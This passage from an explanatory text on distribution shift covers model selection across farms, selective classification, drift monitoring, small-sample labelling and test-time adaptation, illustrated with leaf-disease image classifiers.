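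The rule gained an average of 0.097 points over choosing on the training domains alone, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better in five test domains and worse in nine, with a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 points in one type of car interior. All 64 candidates used the same network and differed only in settings such as learning rate and weight decay, so the result doesn't rule out that leaving out sites helps in choosing between larger changes, such as training with or without background replacement.

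### A choice between two models and four sites

Suppose a potato team has pictures from four farms and two candidate remedies, A and B. For each remedy, the team trains four models, each on pictures from three farms, and tests each model on pictures from the farm left out.

| Remedy | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | 88% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
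| B | 82% | 80% | 79% | 75% | 79% | 75% |

A has the higher average, but B does better on the worst farm. B also does better on Zaveri's score, the mean minus the standard deviation, by 76 to 68.

Which remedy is better in use depends on how common farms like the fourth are. If they make up a share $q$ of deployment farms, and the rest resemble the first three, the expected accuracies are

$$\text{A: } 90 - 32q, \qquad \text{B: } 80.3 - 5.3q.$$

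A is better when $q$ is below 36%, but the team can't tell from one farm in four whether $q$ is 5% or 60%. The three-point difference in means is no more reliable. The gaps between A and B at the four farms are 10, 10, 9 and −17 points, so the mean difference has a standard error of 6.7 points.

The team can learn more by finding out what is unusual about Farm 4. If its soil is red and many farms in the region have red soil, B is the better choice, or the team could add red-soil backgrounds and test again. If the pictures are blurred because of a faulty phone, A is probably better. If a missed infection does far more harm than a needless inspection, the team should compare the harm the errors do as well as accuracy.

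After choosing a remedy, the team retrains the model with it on all four farms. The chosen remedy's score is inflated because it was picked for being the highest, so an unbiased estimate needs a fifth farm that wasn't used in the choice. A team with pictures from only one farm can't make this comparison, but it can set aside pictures from different dates or phones.

### Abstaining and monitoring after release

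A selective classifier labels a picture only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of pictures it labels, and its selective error is the error rate on those pictures. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower selective error.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a large held-out set for choosing the threshold and a conservative confidence bound on the result. If the model makes no mistakes on $n$ accepted pictures, the 95% upper bound on its selective error is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 14% for 20 pictures and 1% for 300. A team with a small dataset therefore can't promise a very low error rate, even if every accepted answer in its test was right.

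The bound also assumes that deployment pictures resemble the held-out ones. Abstention works badly against a shortcut because the model can be confident and wrong. In the earlier leaf example, a classifier that relied on the background could reasonably report 95% confidence on every leaf. If the link between background and label reverses on the farm, nearly all its answers are wrong, but a 90% confidence threshold sends none of them to a person.

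Monitoring looks for a change in the pictures as a group. One standard test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the features of training pictures $x$ with those of recent pictures $z$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z, z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, z),$$

where $k$ measures how similar two pictures' features are. The result is near zero when pictures from different sets are as similar as pictures from the same set. With enough pictures, the test can detect changes that don't affect accuracy, such as a new time of day, so an alarm is a reason to look at some pictures and not yet a reason to retrain. It can also miss a change that the features don't capture, and it can't detect a change in what the labels mean.

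*Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that existing models for diabetic eye disease lack a way to predict whether a new clinic's pictures fall outside what training covered, and proposes a separate safety test for this. Such a test could warn a clinic before it relies on any predictions. It would help more with unseen data shift than with spurious correlation, because a healthy leaf on a familiar farm background can lie well within the range of the training pictures and still mislead the model.

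### Labelling a small deployment sample

Labelling 100 randomly chosen pictures from the farm lets the team estimate the model's accuracy there, which it can't do reliably from unlabelled pictures alone. If the model gets 80 right, its accuracy on that farm is probably between 71% and 87%. The same labels help the team correct for differences in class frequencies between the farm and the training set. Finding 10 diseased leaves among the 100 suggests a disease rate of about 5% to 18%, which is imprecise but may still rule out the training set's rate of 50%.

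Comparing two models needs fewer labels, because pictures on which they agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose two models with the same two possible answers disagree on 20% of a large set of unlabelled pictures. A specialist labels 50 of these at random, and A is right on 35 and B on 15. A is then ahead by

$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{35}{50} - \frac{15}{50}\right) = 0.08,$$

or 8 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. Labelling 50 pictures chosen at random from the whole set would give a standard error of about 6.2 points. The disagreements reveal nothing about how often both models are wrong together, so the team still needs a random sample to estimate accuracy.

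Labels can also guide updates while the model is in use. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes a method that uses a limited labelling budget on the batches predicted to be most useful. It sets the cut-off from recent batches, and results were worse when it used only one. Developers using such a method should reserve some labels for a random sample, since batches chosen for their usefulness are unlikely to represent the deployment distribution.

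### Adapting to unlabelled deployment pictures

Test-time adaptation changes a released model using the unlabelled pictures it receives. Batch-normalisation adaptation is one example. Another common approach adjusts a few weights to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y,$$

which is low when the model is confident. This can help if the correct answers already tend to be the confident ones. If the model is confidently following a shortcut, reducing entropy gives it no reason to stop.

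*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) uses a simple model to show when adaptation helps. Suppose a disease reading averages $\mu = 2$ for diseased leaves and $-2$ for healthy ones, with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. The classes are equally common in training, and the model calls every leaf above zero diseased. In deployment, the average reading rises from 0 to 1.2, and adaptation moves the threshold to the new average. The table shows the error with a large batch of pictures for two possible causes of the rise.

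| Cause | Original threshold | Adapted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Different light adds 1.2 to every reading | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Diseased leaves rise from 50% to 80% | 2.3% | 17.0% |

When disease becomes more common, a doubtful leaf is more likely to be diseased, so the best threshold is lower. Adaptation instead raises the threshold. The average reading is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to choose the right action. This agrees with Paul's finding that adaptation did more harm where class frequencies differed more.

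Adaptation can also hurt when the light really has changed, if the change is small or the batch is. The average of $n$ pictures is itself uncertain, and adaptation helps only when the shift exceeds about

$$\delta_c = \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This value is 0.5 for 20 pictures and 0.1 for 500. Jhawar and Wang also tested established methods on distorted photographs and on changes of drawing style. Sometimes changing the order of the same pictures changed which method worked best. A farmer who photographs all the diseased plants in one corner of a field before moving on gives the model this kind of unevenly ordered series.

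Low prediction entropy is a poor sign that adaptation has worked. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted a model to blurred ImageNet pictures one at a time, using five random seeds. After adaptation, the entropies were all between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. So underspecification persists after deployment, and entropy can't identify the most accurate of the five runs. Adapting several copies of the model in different ways and combining their predictions improved accuracy by about one to four percentage points across their main tests.

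Without labels, developers can't tune test-time adaptation methods in the usual way. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that, for outlining structures in medical images, results depend heavily on the learning rate, the number of updates and the layers updated. Entropy and similar substitutes for accuracy fluctuated too much to give stable results across medical centres. Time limits can also matter. *Tempora* (2026) tests adaptation under the time constraints of a working system, and in one comparison a method did worse than no adaptation in all 240 cases.

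The safest default is therefore to leave the released model unchanged until there is evidence that an adapted version is better. A team can run both versions on the same deployment pictures and show users only the original's answers. Labelling 50 of the pictures on which they disagree, as in the comparison of A and B, would show which version does better on that farm at that time. The team would need to repeat the check when the season or the amount of disease changes.
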